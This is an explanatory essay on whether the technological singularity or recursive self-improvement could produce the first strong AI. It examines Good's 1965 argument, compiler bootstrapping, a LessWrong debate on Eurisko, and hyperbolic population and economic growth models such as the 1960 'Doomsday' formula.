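# Can the technological singularity be used to build strong AI? The bootstrapping argument and the conditions for self-improvement

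## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology advances so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. In the best-known version, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. A machine that designs machines better than people do builds an improved machine, which builds a better one in turn, and progress keeps accelerating. The process therefore starts with strong AI, meaning a machine that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work, or with something more capable.

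The question is whether the same runaway growth could also produce the strong AI. If self-improvement is so powerful, engineers might write a modest program and let it improve itself. This would require the growth to be under way before the machine that causes it existed.

Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have looked forward to self-improving software since the field began, often as an easier way to get AI than writing it directly. He quotes Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult's. He also mentions critics who think the process needs greater-than-human ability to start, a "Catch 22". A milder version of their objection, the bootstrapping argument, holds that an intelligence explosion needs strong AI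 to begin and so cannot be the way to build it. The strength of this argument depends largely on what one means by "singularity", "strong AI" and "self-improvement", all of which people use loosely.

### Three uses of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were treating several ideas about the singularity as one, and sorted them into schools that make different claims.

One school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, uses "singularity" to mean accelerating growth. It argues that existing technology helps people develop new technology faster, so each century brings more change than the one before, and people who expect the future to move at the pace of the past will underestimate it. Human inventors with steadily better tools would be enough to sustain this growth, without machines doing any of the thinking. Strong AI could be one of its later products,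 so using the singularity to build strong AI would not be circular in this sense.

A second school uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, and this sense makes the question circular. Human brains have so far produced all technology. Yudkowsky argues that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest existing ones, those minds can use their intelligence to produce still smarter ones, creating a feedback loop. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction sets off more than one other.

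In the third use, which goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the singularity is a point past which prediction fails. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind would do. That may be true, but it describes a limit on foresight, not a process anyone could use to build something.

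These ideas contradict one another only in their strong forms. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extrapolates today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. By doing so, that person denies both that the future becomes unpredictable and that progress speeds up once the AI takes over the work.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where a quantity can grow without limit as it approaches a certain point. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) shows how increasing computer speed could produce one. Suppose that human-level AI designs computer chips, and that doubling their speed always takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three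 months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years.

Chalmers notes that physics rules out the infinity, but he thinks the limits probably lie far above human processing. He calls this process a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a mind could become faster without becoming cleverer. The first supposition is the one that matters for the circle, because the calculation starts with human-level AI already at work and does not explain where that AI came from.

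### The argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

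That is very compressed. With the steps that Chalmers supplies, it runs like this:

1. People design a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any person.
2. A more intelligent designer is a better designer, so M1 is better than people at designing machines.
3. M1 can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design.
4. M1 is itself something that people designed, so it is no better than their best. The new machine, M2, is therefore more intelligent than M1.
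5. M2 now stands to M1 as M1 stood to people. The same reasoning gives M3, and so on.

The fourth step matters most because it compares M1 with its own makers. That comparison is why M1 can design a machine better than itself, rather than only outperform people. The steps describe what each machine can do. The sequence happens only if every machine uses its ability, and Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop it.

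Suppose people design an M1 that is less intelligent than they are. The second step of the argument then fails, because M1 is a worse designer than its makers, and the later steps depend on the second. M1 might still be able to improve itself. Good's reasoning gives a sufficient condition for starting an intelligence explosion, but it does not establish whether a weaker condition would also be enough. Much of the dispute over bootstrapping depends on whether one treats Good's condition as necessary too.

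A strong AI that only matches people is not ultraintelligent, so the second step gives it no advantage over them as a designer. Chalmers addresses this by distinguishing "AI", a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, from "AI+", one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He treats the step from AI to AI+ as a separate premise, which he supports by pointing to continuing advances in computer technology. Good's argument applies only once AI+ exists.

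Good expected people, not an explosion, to produce the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought they would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he guessed that they would build the machine from vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design only the ones that came after it. Six years earlier, he had been less definite about how capable the starting machine must be. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people have a machine that is "good enough", they can put it to work designing a better one, and an explosion will then follow. That wording allows the starting machine to be well below its makers' level, which the 1965 definition rules out.

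### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" has another meaning in the philosophy of mind, so readers from that field may misread the question. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He distinguished this from weak AI, the claim that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind.

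Searle attacked the strong claim with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols handed in. He becomes so good at this that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however convincing the output.

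Whether or not that is right, it concerns understanding rather than ability. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered simple questions about stories set in restaurants. If it had literally understood the stories, it would have been strong AI in his sense, but useless for designing machines. Conversely, a program that did everything an AI researcher does without understanding any of it would fail his test but could still build its successor.

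Runaway growth depends only on ability, so the human-level sense of "strong AI" is the relevant one here. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Even if Searle's objection were entirely correct, the circularity would remain.

### Learning, self-modification and recursive self-improvement

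"Self-improvement" is the loosest of these terms. Many ordinary programs change themselves, and most of those changes are unrelated to an intelligence explosion.

An email filter learns to recognise junk by adjusting its internal numbers each time a user marks a message as junk, and it makes fewer mistakes as a result. In ordinary learning like this, the procedure that adjusts the numbers stays as the programmers wrote it, so the filter gets no better at learning. Yampolskiy classes this kind of self-tuning as weak self-improvement, and he observes that the gains soon shrink once the easy ones have been made.

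Self-modification means only that a program changes its own code, and the change need not improve anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their code so that detection software will not recognise them, but they still do what they did before.

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement also raises a system's ability to make the next one. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". For example, someone might run a fault-finding program on its own code and discover a fault that had kept it from detecting a whole class of errors. After the repair, the program finds errors it used to miss, including more of its own. This example is invented. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working software of this kind was known to exist.

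A program can also improve itself without getting very far. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a machine, and some compilers also make the result run faster. Yampolskiy suggests that if someone ran such a compiler on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. His figures are illustrations, not measurements. The gains run out because a faster compiler finishes sooner but still applies the same optimizations.

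Other definitions require more. Yampolskiy adds that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns, and *Recursive self improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this discussion, requires each step to yield exponentially more improvement than the last. Both conditions are too strong for a definition, because a system can become better at improving itself while the remaining improvements become harder to find. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by the AI company Anthropic of how it uses its own models, instead defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached that point.

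The circle also depends on what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A single program would have to supply every improvement from its own abilities. If the "self" is a whole laboratory, with its staff and AI tools, people can supply whatever the tools lack, so the process could begin with quite weak AI. Yampolskiy counts such mixed teams as indirect recursive improvement but is reluctant to call this self-improvement, since the human scientists in the loop do not change.

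### Where it starts, and whether it speeds up

Two questions are left, and people who argue about bootstrapping often answer one of them and take the other as settled.

Could the process start below human level, with a program well short of strong AI making real improvements to its own ability to improve? The 1965 argument does not cover this case.

Whether the process would then keep speeding up is a separate question. The self-compiling compiler starts improving itself far below human level, but it soon stops. Even an endless series of improvements can add up to little. If one generation is 10% better than the last, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the machines will always be improving but will never be more than 22% better than the first.

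*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a philosopher's case against the intelligence explosion, explains how much growth would have to speed up. Intelligence that goes from 1 unit to 2 and then to 4 in equal periods is growing exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, but this may still be too slow. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and at 2% a year it would take almost 350. Most models of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In one model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

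Such growth would also have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites more recent projections in which it levels off at around 11 billion. Fast early growth is weak evidence about later growth, and for AI he thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect the acceleration to continue through many orders of magnitude.

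Self-improvement could build strong AI without an intelligence explosion, a possibility that the word "singularity" tends to hide. For example, a program could start below human level, improve itself at a steady and unspectacular pace, and reach strong AI after some decades.

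## The bootstrapping argument, premise by premise

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion could build the first strong AI have at least three reasons. Some argue that the explosion would come too late because it starts with strong AI. Others believe that a program cannot improve on the work of programmers cleverer than itself, which would rule out even slow self-improvement below human level. A third group objects that the argument for an explosion assumes people can build the machine that starts it. These objections have different premises, so one can accept the first and reject the others.

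### The order of events

The argument from timing is the simplest:

1. An intelligence explosion begins only when a strong AI starts designing better machines.
2. The strong AI must therefore exist before the explosion begins.
3. A process cannot build something that existed before the process began.
4. An intelligence explosion therefore cannot build the first strong AI.

The word "first" is necessary because, once one laboratory had a strong AI, an intelligence explosion could produce any number of others, including cheaper ones or ones with very different designs. With that qualification, the argument is sound if its opening premise is true, since the rest follows from that premise and the fact that causes do not come after their effects.

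Some defenders of the intelligence explosion accept the opening premise. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that an explosion is very likely once a certain kind of machine exists. Its "one absolute prerequisite" is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for strong AI) smart enough to understand its own design. A machine might have enough general ability to run a household and still be useless in an AI laboratory. If people had only machines like that, there would be "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought would still limit progress.

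Loosemore and Goertzel do not count the period in which people develop and train the first suitable system as part of the explosion. They date its start from the moment when a sufficiently qualified AGI begins work at an AGI research laboratory. They would count an increase to between 100 and 1,000 times human level as an explosion, and would still call it an explosion of sorts if it took a century.

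Their treatment of objections shows how much they leave out. One objection is that AI software is so complex that even an AI that understood its own code would struggle to improve it. They reply that the AI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware to run on. They also argue that if one AGI became a world expert in some field, people could clone it to get a whole community of experts. They set aside the question of whether complexity could prevent people from building the first AGI at all.

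Both of their remedies need an expert machine to speed up or copy. A thousand copies of a program that cannot do AI research still cannot do it. Speed has the same limitation. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts an example from Vernor Vinge to show that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Faster or more numerous weak programs can be very useful to human researchers but do not replace them. In this account, the explosion comes after strong AI partly because two of its main drivers, speeding up and copying an expert machine, are not available earlier.

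*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) makes the same division. It defends one claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and another that if people create it, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Because the second claim is conditional on human-level AI, it cannot be a reason to expect human-level AI.

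An online reference entry, *intelligence explosion*, defines the term differently, as what happens when a machine gets "fast, consistent returns" over an extended period on work it puts into improving its own cognitive powers. This definition does not mention human level, so a program far below that level would already be exploding if it got such returns, and it might become strong AI along the way. Loosemore and Goertzel say that one could also describe a much larger intelligence explosion that has long been under way, with theirs as only the third phase, but they prefer to follow Good's usage.

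The argument from timing therefore holds by definition if "intelligence explosion" means growth that strong AI starts, but it doesn't show what weaker programs can do. Similarly, a person's adult earnings can't have paid for their childhood, but this doesn't show that children can't earn money.

### How programmers bootstrap a compiler

Programmers have long faced a circle of this kind, because they often write a language's compiler in the language itself. A C compiler written in C can't run until another C compiler has translated it, so it seems impossible to get the first one.

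The solution is to make the first compiler by other means and keep it small. *Compiler Quest*, an online account of one such project, compares the work to gaining levels in a role-playing game. The programmer begins with a primitive compiler whose only merit is that it can build itself. Its language is so unpleasant that the programmer can bear to write only a few improvements. The old compiler then translates the improved version, which accepts a slightly better language, making the next improvements easier to write. The project's first compiler does little more than turn expressions with parentheses into a plainer notation, and it doesn't check its input for mistakes.

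The argument from timing applies to compilers, since no C compiler built the first C compiler. But this hardly matters to someone who wants a good compiler, because compiling comes in degrees. A crude compiler for a tiny language already does part of the job, which is enough to make the next compiler easier to produce.

The process can also stop very quickly, as the science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Suppose you have a C compiler, CompilerZero, that runs slowly and produces slow programs. You write a better compiler in C, designed to produce fast programs, and compile it with CompilerZero, the only compiler you have. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself because CompilerZero made it. You then use CompilerOne to compile its own source code. This gives you CompilerTwo, which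 runs fast and produces fast programs.

| Compiler | How you get it | How it runs | Programs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | You already have it | Slowly | Slow |
| CompilerOne | CompilerZero translates your new source code | Slowly | Fast |
| CompilerTwo | CompilerOne translates the same source code | Fast | Fast |
| Another copy of CompilerTwo | CompilerTwo translates the same source code | Fast | Fast |

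When CompilerTwo compiles its own source code, it produces another CompilerTwo and never a CompilerThree, however often you repeat the exercise. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo differ in speed, but they follow the same translation rules, which you wrote in the source code, so they produce the same machine code from the same text. The improvement of Yampolskiy's hypothetical compiler slowed gradually, whereas this one improves only once.

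To get any further, somebody has to write better rules. Chiang points out that programmers have bootstrapped compilers since the 1960s and that compilers have improved enormously in that time, but that human programmers made all the improvements. In *Compiler Quest*, too, the compiler improves because a person adds features between stages.

Compilers show that a process that depends on its own earlier products can still be started. People make the first stage by other means, and each later stage is made with the help of the one before. Compilers do not show that a program can think of the improvements itself. For AI, much depends on whether research comes in degrees, as compiling does, so that a weak program could do a useful part of it. According to the next version of the bootstrapping argument, it could not.

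### Whether a program can improve on its programmers' work

In 2009, users of LessWrong discussed whether to rebuild Eurisko, a self-modifying program from the early 1980s. During the discussion, *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), the user rwallace called recursive self-improvement a figment of the imagination. One of his reasons was a claim about capability, which one can set out as follows:

1. Any significant AI program is the best work of highly skilled human programmers.
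2. To make a qualitative improvement on that work, a program would have to be at least as smart as they are.
3. A program below human level is not as smart as they are.
4. No program below human level can therefore make a qualitative improvement to itself.
5. Self-improvement is therefore irrelevant until people have reached human level by other means.

This argument is much bolder than the one from timing. It does not depend on the definition of an explosion, and if it works, it also rules out a weak program that improves itself slowly over decades. Good had argued that a machine better than its makers would be enough to start the process. According to rwallace, a machine would have to be at least equal to its makers before it could contribute anything that mattered.

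The premise about the programmers' best work is weaker than it sounds. Programmers work to deadlines, so their best work is what they managed in the time they had. A spelling checker could not write a page of a novel, but it can find mistakes in a novelist's manuscript because it checks every word without tiring. A program that tried a million small changes to its own code might likewise find some that its programmers would have approved of but never had time to look for.

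One commenter in the thread, responding to the word "qualitative", thought that Eurisko had improved itself in important ways that its author, Douglas Lenat, could not have managed by hand. rwallace thought that the changes it had made to itself were trivial, and that its real successes were in a war game whose rules Lenat had given it. He would call it self-improvement only if a program developed a substantial body of code useful for something other than games. They could hardly settle the matter because, as another commenter remarked, nobody but Lenat had seen the source code.

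The compiler for Halide, a programming language Chiang describes, is a clearer example of a program outperforming people who are far more intelligent than it is. Halide is only for image processing, and because its purpose is so specific, its compiler can produce machine code as good as a human programmer's, or better. No one would say the compiler is as smart as the programmer, so it isn't generally true that only an equal can improve on skilled work.

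But a Halide compiler cannot compile itself, because Halide lacks features needed to write a compiler. That takes a general-purpose language, and general-purpose compilers have trouble matching human programmers. Chiang thinks the reason applies to AI too. The more you know about a program's purpose, the better you can optimise it, and it is hard to know what to optimise in a system that has to handle every kind of problem. This suggests that rwallace could still defend a narrower claim, that a program below human level may beat experts at some tasks, but not at improving a program like itself.

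Hall (2007) argues in *Self-improving AI* that evolution faces the same difficulty as an AI program that searches for improvements, because each structure it builds enlarges the space of possible next steps. Yet evolution did not stall at single-celled life, as this would lead one to expect, and it produced human intelligence without having any intelligence of its own. Hall infers that evolution must have some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to adapt. Evolution proves that something less intelligent can produce something more intelligent. But it took billions of years, and nobody has yet shown how to copy whatever keeps it going, so it does not prove that a program could do the same in a useful amount of time.

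#### Telling an improvement from a bug

A second difficulty rwallace raised was testing. Whether a change improves a program depends on the world as well as the program, so he thought a program that examined only itself could not tell an improvement from a bug. A commenter suggested that the program could write its successor, test it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), and hand over control only if the successor worked.

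Although rwallace liked this approach for many purposes, he did not think it could work for recursive self-improvement. If the present program is version N, what matters most in version N+1 is its ability to create version N+2. To test that, you have to let it create version N+2 and see whether the result is any good. But what matters most in version N+2 is its ability to create version N+3, so the test never ends.

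The commenter's answer was to test the successor on ordinary programming problems instead. Version N can choose problems that it finds hard to solve but whose solutions it can check. There are many such problems. For example, it is hard to find the two large primes that were multiplied to produce a given number, but checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication. If version N+1 solves problems that version N could not, it is probably the better programmer, and it will probably be better at programming its own successor too.

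This does stop the regress, as long as versions that do better on the test problems are also better at designing AI. The commenter thought that abilities were closely enough related for this to work. But a new version could become excellent at the test problems without improving at anything else, and the less the tests resemble AI research, the weaker the evidence they provide of skill at it.

Not every goal can be turned into a test. A program can look for a faster way to index data and prove that the result still meets the specification. But rwallace objected that it cannot do the same for an intuitive user interface, because nobody can write down exactly what "intuitive" means, and what counts as intuitive depends on people, whom the program cannot understand by examining itself. The commenter replied that an AI is allowed to learn from its environment. It could presumably show the interface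 to users and see how well they can use it.

None of this depends much on how intelligent the program is. Even a weak program can keep its good changes and discard its bad ones if it has a reliable test, while a brilliant program without one has to guess which are which. If testing is a serious obstacle to self-improvement, it remains one at human level, so it gives no particular reason to expect self-improvement to begin there.

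#### Help from something less capable

Even if rwallace was right that no program below human level can make an important improvement to itself without help, such programs might still be relevant to building strong AI, because people can work with them. To conclude that they are irrelevant, rwallace also needs the premise that a program's help is worthless unless the program is as capable as the people it helps.

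That premise is hard to believe. No compiler is the equal of the programmer who uses it, but very few programmers would choose to work without one. Another commenter in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* suggested thinking of Eurisko as a "successful cognitive assistant" to Lenat. The program turned up possibilities, and he recognised the ones worth pursuing. If so, Lenat did better with Eurisko than he would have done alone, even though the program was far less capable than he was.

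rwallace himself does not seem to have believed the premise either. He was working on tools that would look for faster versions of an algorithm and prove that they met a specification, and he thought these tools could make software engineering significantly more productive. He also argued that civilisation needs smarter software to help it deal with complexity. He doubted that recursive self-improvement would work, but he described how he would build a safe AI if it did. He would build a series of self-improving systems, starting with crude ones of low intelligence and using them to develop better designs for the later ones, much as programmers bootstrap a compiler.

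He could fairly answer that people using better tools is not self-improvement. His argument is reasonable against expecting a weak program, left alone with its own code, to produce strong AI, but it has little force if the "self" is a whole laboratory. The programs' help may still amount to very little if they do only the easy parts and people still have to do the slow ones. Loosemore and Goertzel's "growth as usual" is roughly that situation. But then the help is small because so much of the work is left to do, not because it came from something less intelligent.

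### Whether the case for an explosion assumes its conclusion

The last version is a complaint about how people argue for an explosion. Many of them treat human intelligence as a tipping point. People, they say, are the only creatures on the planet intelligent enough to design new intelligence, and the intelligence they design will not have to wait for slow biological reproduction and evolution. Once machines reach human level, therefore, their intelligence should run away. Walsh replies that this argument "supposes its conclusion". His objection runs:

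1. An explosion needs a starting machine that is intelligent enough to set it off.
2. People have to design that machine.
3. The argument for a tipping point at human level assumes that people are intelligent enough to design it.
4. Whether they are is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.
5. The argument is therefore circular.

Walsh adds that people might be able to design a superhuman AI that was still not intelligent enough to set off an explosion. He also asks whether "human level" means the level of an average person or that of the smartest person who ever lived, which makes a large difference. Chiang imagines an AI equal to an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for a year. That gives it a century of working time, which at a thousand lines of code a day is almost enough to write Windows XP. But it might not have the new idea needed to build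 a more intelligent AI, because an average programmer might never have that idea, even in a century.

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". He and Loosemore therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow strong AI, but neither expects an explosion to produce it.

His charge is fair when someone argues that an intelligence explosion is coming because humans are unique. People are plainly the best designers on Earth, but that does not show they are good enough to start one. Chimpanzees use tools better than most animals do, yet, as Hall observes, they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it.

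Good's 1965 argument is not circular in this way, because it describes only what an ultraintelligent machine could do if people built one. Chiang compares it to St Anselm's ontological argument, which defines God as the greatest being we can imagine and concludes that such a being must exist. He thinks both arguments draw much of their conclusion from a definition. This is a little unfair to Good, who did not claim to prove that the machine would exist. But it is a fair objection to anyone who starts from Good's definition and forgets that his conclusions hold only if people build the machine.

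The same mistake would make an intelligence explosion look like a way of building strong AI. A sufficiently good program may be able to improve itself until it becomes strong AI, but people do not know how to build that program either. Starting with it is progress only if it is easier to build than strong AI itself, and the power of later self-improvement is no evidence that it is.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh's paper point by point. Walsh had argued that human intelligence is nothing special, just as Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes. Yampolskiy replies that some experts regard human-level intelligence as special because of the Church–Turing thesis, a principle in the theory of computation.

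A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules and has an endless tape for memory. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly those functions of whole numbers that some Turing machine can compute. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, so in theory it can do anything an ordinary computer can. Yampolskiy takes the thesis to put human intelligence on a level with this machine, although he notes that people still dispute whether the thesis can be proved.

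This answer to Walsh has two weaknesses. First, an ordinary home computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, so if universality were enough to set off an explosion, there would have been one long ago. Second, the thesis concerns what a person could compute by following instructions, not which instructions they could think of. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out a strong AI's program by hand, but only after somebody had written it. Walsh asked whether people are clever enough to write that program, so his charge of circularity remains unanswered even if the thesis does make human level special.

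Even building a machine exactly as intelligent as people would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. That machine could build another of the same level, but Hall points out that this doesn't imply that either people or the machine could go on improving without limit. He reports that many AI researchers call the belief in a machine that could do so the "bootstrap fallacy". Despite its similar name, the bootstrapping argument is a separate objection about where self-improvement can begin, rather than how far it can go.

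Yampolskiy thinks one can argue that self-improvement requires roughly human-level intelligence, but he says that nobody knows the minimum and that a self-improving system below human level "can't be excluded". That possibility is enough to leave rwallace's argument unproved. He adds that human level might be too low, because human programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

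## Runaway growth that does not begin with strong AI

The argument from timing works only if runaway growth needs strong AI to start it. If runaway technological growth can start for some other reason, strong AI can be one of its results without circularity. Some economists and physicists think the historical record shows such growth thousands of years before the first computer.

### More people, more ideas

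People may once have sustained it simply by having children. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models the process as a loop:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions.
2. Everyone can use an invention without using it up. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the whole population.
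3. Better technology gets more food from the same land.
4. When people have more than they need to get by, they raise more children, until there are enough mouths to bring incomes back down.

The larger population then makes the next inventions sooner, so the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The arithmetic is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, but human inventors replace the AI chip designers.

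Weaker feedback than in the example still leads to infinity at a finite date, although the date may be a long way off. Let N be the size of something that grows by a × N^(1+p) a year, where a is a constant and ^ marks a power. If p is zero, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. If p is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes only 1/2^p as long as the one before, so N becomes infinite after a total time of T ÷ (1 − 1/2^p), where T is the time of the first doubling. This total is 2T when p = 1, as in the example, and about 15T when p = 0.1.

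In Kremer's data, world population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. The early figures are rough estimates from archaeology, but early growth was certainly very slow.

Technology might have sped up for reasons unrelated to the number of people, so Kremer also looked at regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. In 1500 the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of Australia. The Tasmanians lacked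 the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had forgotten how to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

Kremer puts the probability of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120. But with only five regions, some other advantage of the larger ones could have produced the same order. The model also badly underestimates population density in the Americas in 1500, predicting about 0.06 people per square kilometre, compared with Kremer's own estimate of 0.36.

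### A date for infinity

Three members of an electrical engineering department had already worked out when the population would become infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that because people can communicate, they can combine against nature instead of competing like fruit flies in a milk bottle. A larger population might then be a more productive one. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

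N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N becomes infinite. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The original paper gives the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

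The curve itself fitted well, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula went on working for more than three decades after 1960, and then failed completely:

| Middle of the year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
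|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | About 8.2 billion |

So close to its final date, the formula changes very fast. For the start of 2025, only six months earlier, it gives 96 billion.

According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the real population was still above the curve in 1994, but by then it was growing more slowly than the curve required. To follow the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and was about 1.8% in the 1980s in Kremer's data. The population was still above the curve only because it had been above it in 1960. This may be why accounts disagree about when the curve failed.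 *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from soon after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it from the late 1970s.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that slowing population growth would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just over two children. Kremer's simpler explanation for the slowdown is that technology kept improving but no longer made the population grow faster, which had been the last step of the loop. Inventions eventually came faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because their working time is worth more.

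The loop may not have followed a single law even while it lasted. Yakovenko fitted new curves to data up to 2023 and found that the steep hyperbola applies only from about 1700 to 2000. A much slower curve fits the thousands of years before that, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His steep curve reaches infinity in 2030, and he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people that year and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This forecast depends heavily on how he chose to bend the curve. In the projections that Thorstad cites, the population levels off much higher, at about 11 billion.

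### From people to output

An economy can keep growing while families stay small, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Roodman therefore modelled the world's annual economic output instead of its population.

In one of his examples, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation it triples everything, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

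Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, a period in which annual output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. The model includes random shocks that represent plagues and wars. According to the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69.

He does not treat these figures as a forecast. The model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century when he gives it only earlier data, and it overestimates growth at all four points he tested since 1990. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers a reason for the recent slowness. If ideas become harder to find, even steady progress takes a growing number of researchers, and growth can accelerate only if extra output leads to extra people, as it did for most of history. Davidson (2021),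 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise thinks that falling birth rates help explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, after thousands of years in which world growth sped up.

For growth to accelerate again, something other than a growing population would have to supply the extra inventors. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate, and Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI might turn money into researchers. But this makes the argument partly circular, because accelerating growth was supposed to produce strong AI and now needs AI that can do research before it can resume. Whether AI below human level would be enough depends on whether each gain speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next gain increases.

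Ordinary growth avoids this difficulty. An economy that grows by 2% or 3% a year can keep funding AI research for decades, which may be enough to produce strong AI if strong AI is possible.

### Infinities that exist only on paper

Some critics dismiss the singularity as an artefact of the mathematics, because many equations produce infinities that do not occur in nature. For example, a standard approximation for air flowing over a wing makes the pressure infinite at the speed of sound. Aircraft can fly faster than sound, so the infinity shows only that the approximation has stopped working.

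The doomsday formula fails both in the distant past and as the population approaches infinity. Its creators calculated that it implies a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows that the hyperbola can be derived from a more general equation for growth with positive feedback, but only by using an approximation that is valid while the population is small and breaks down as it approaches infinity.

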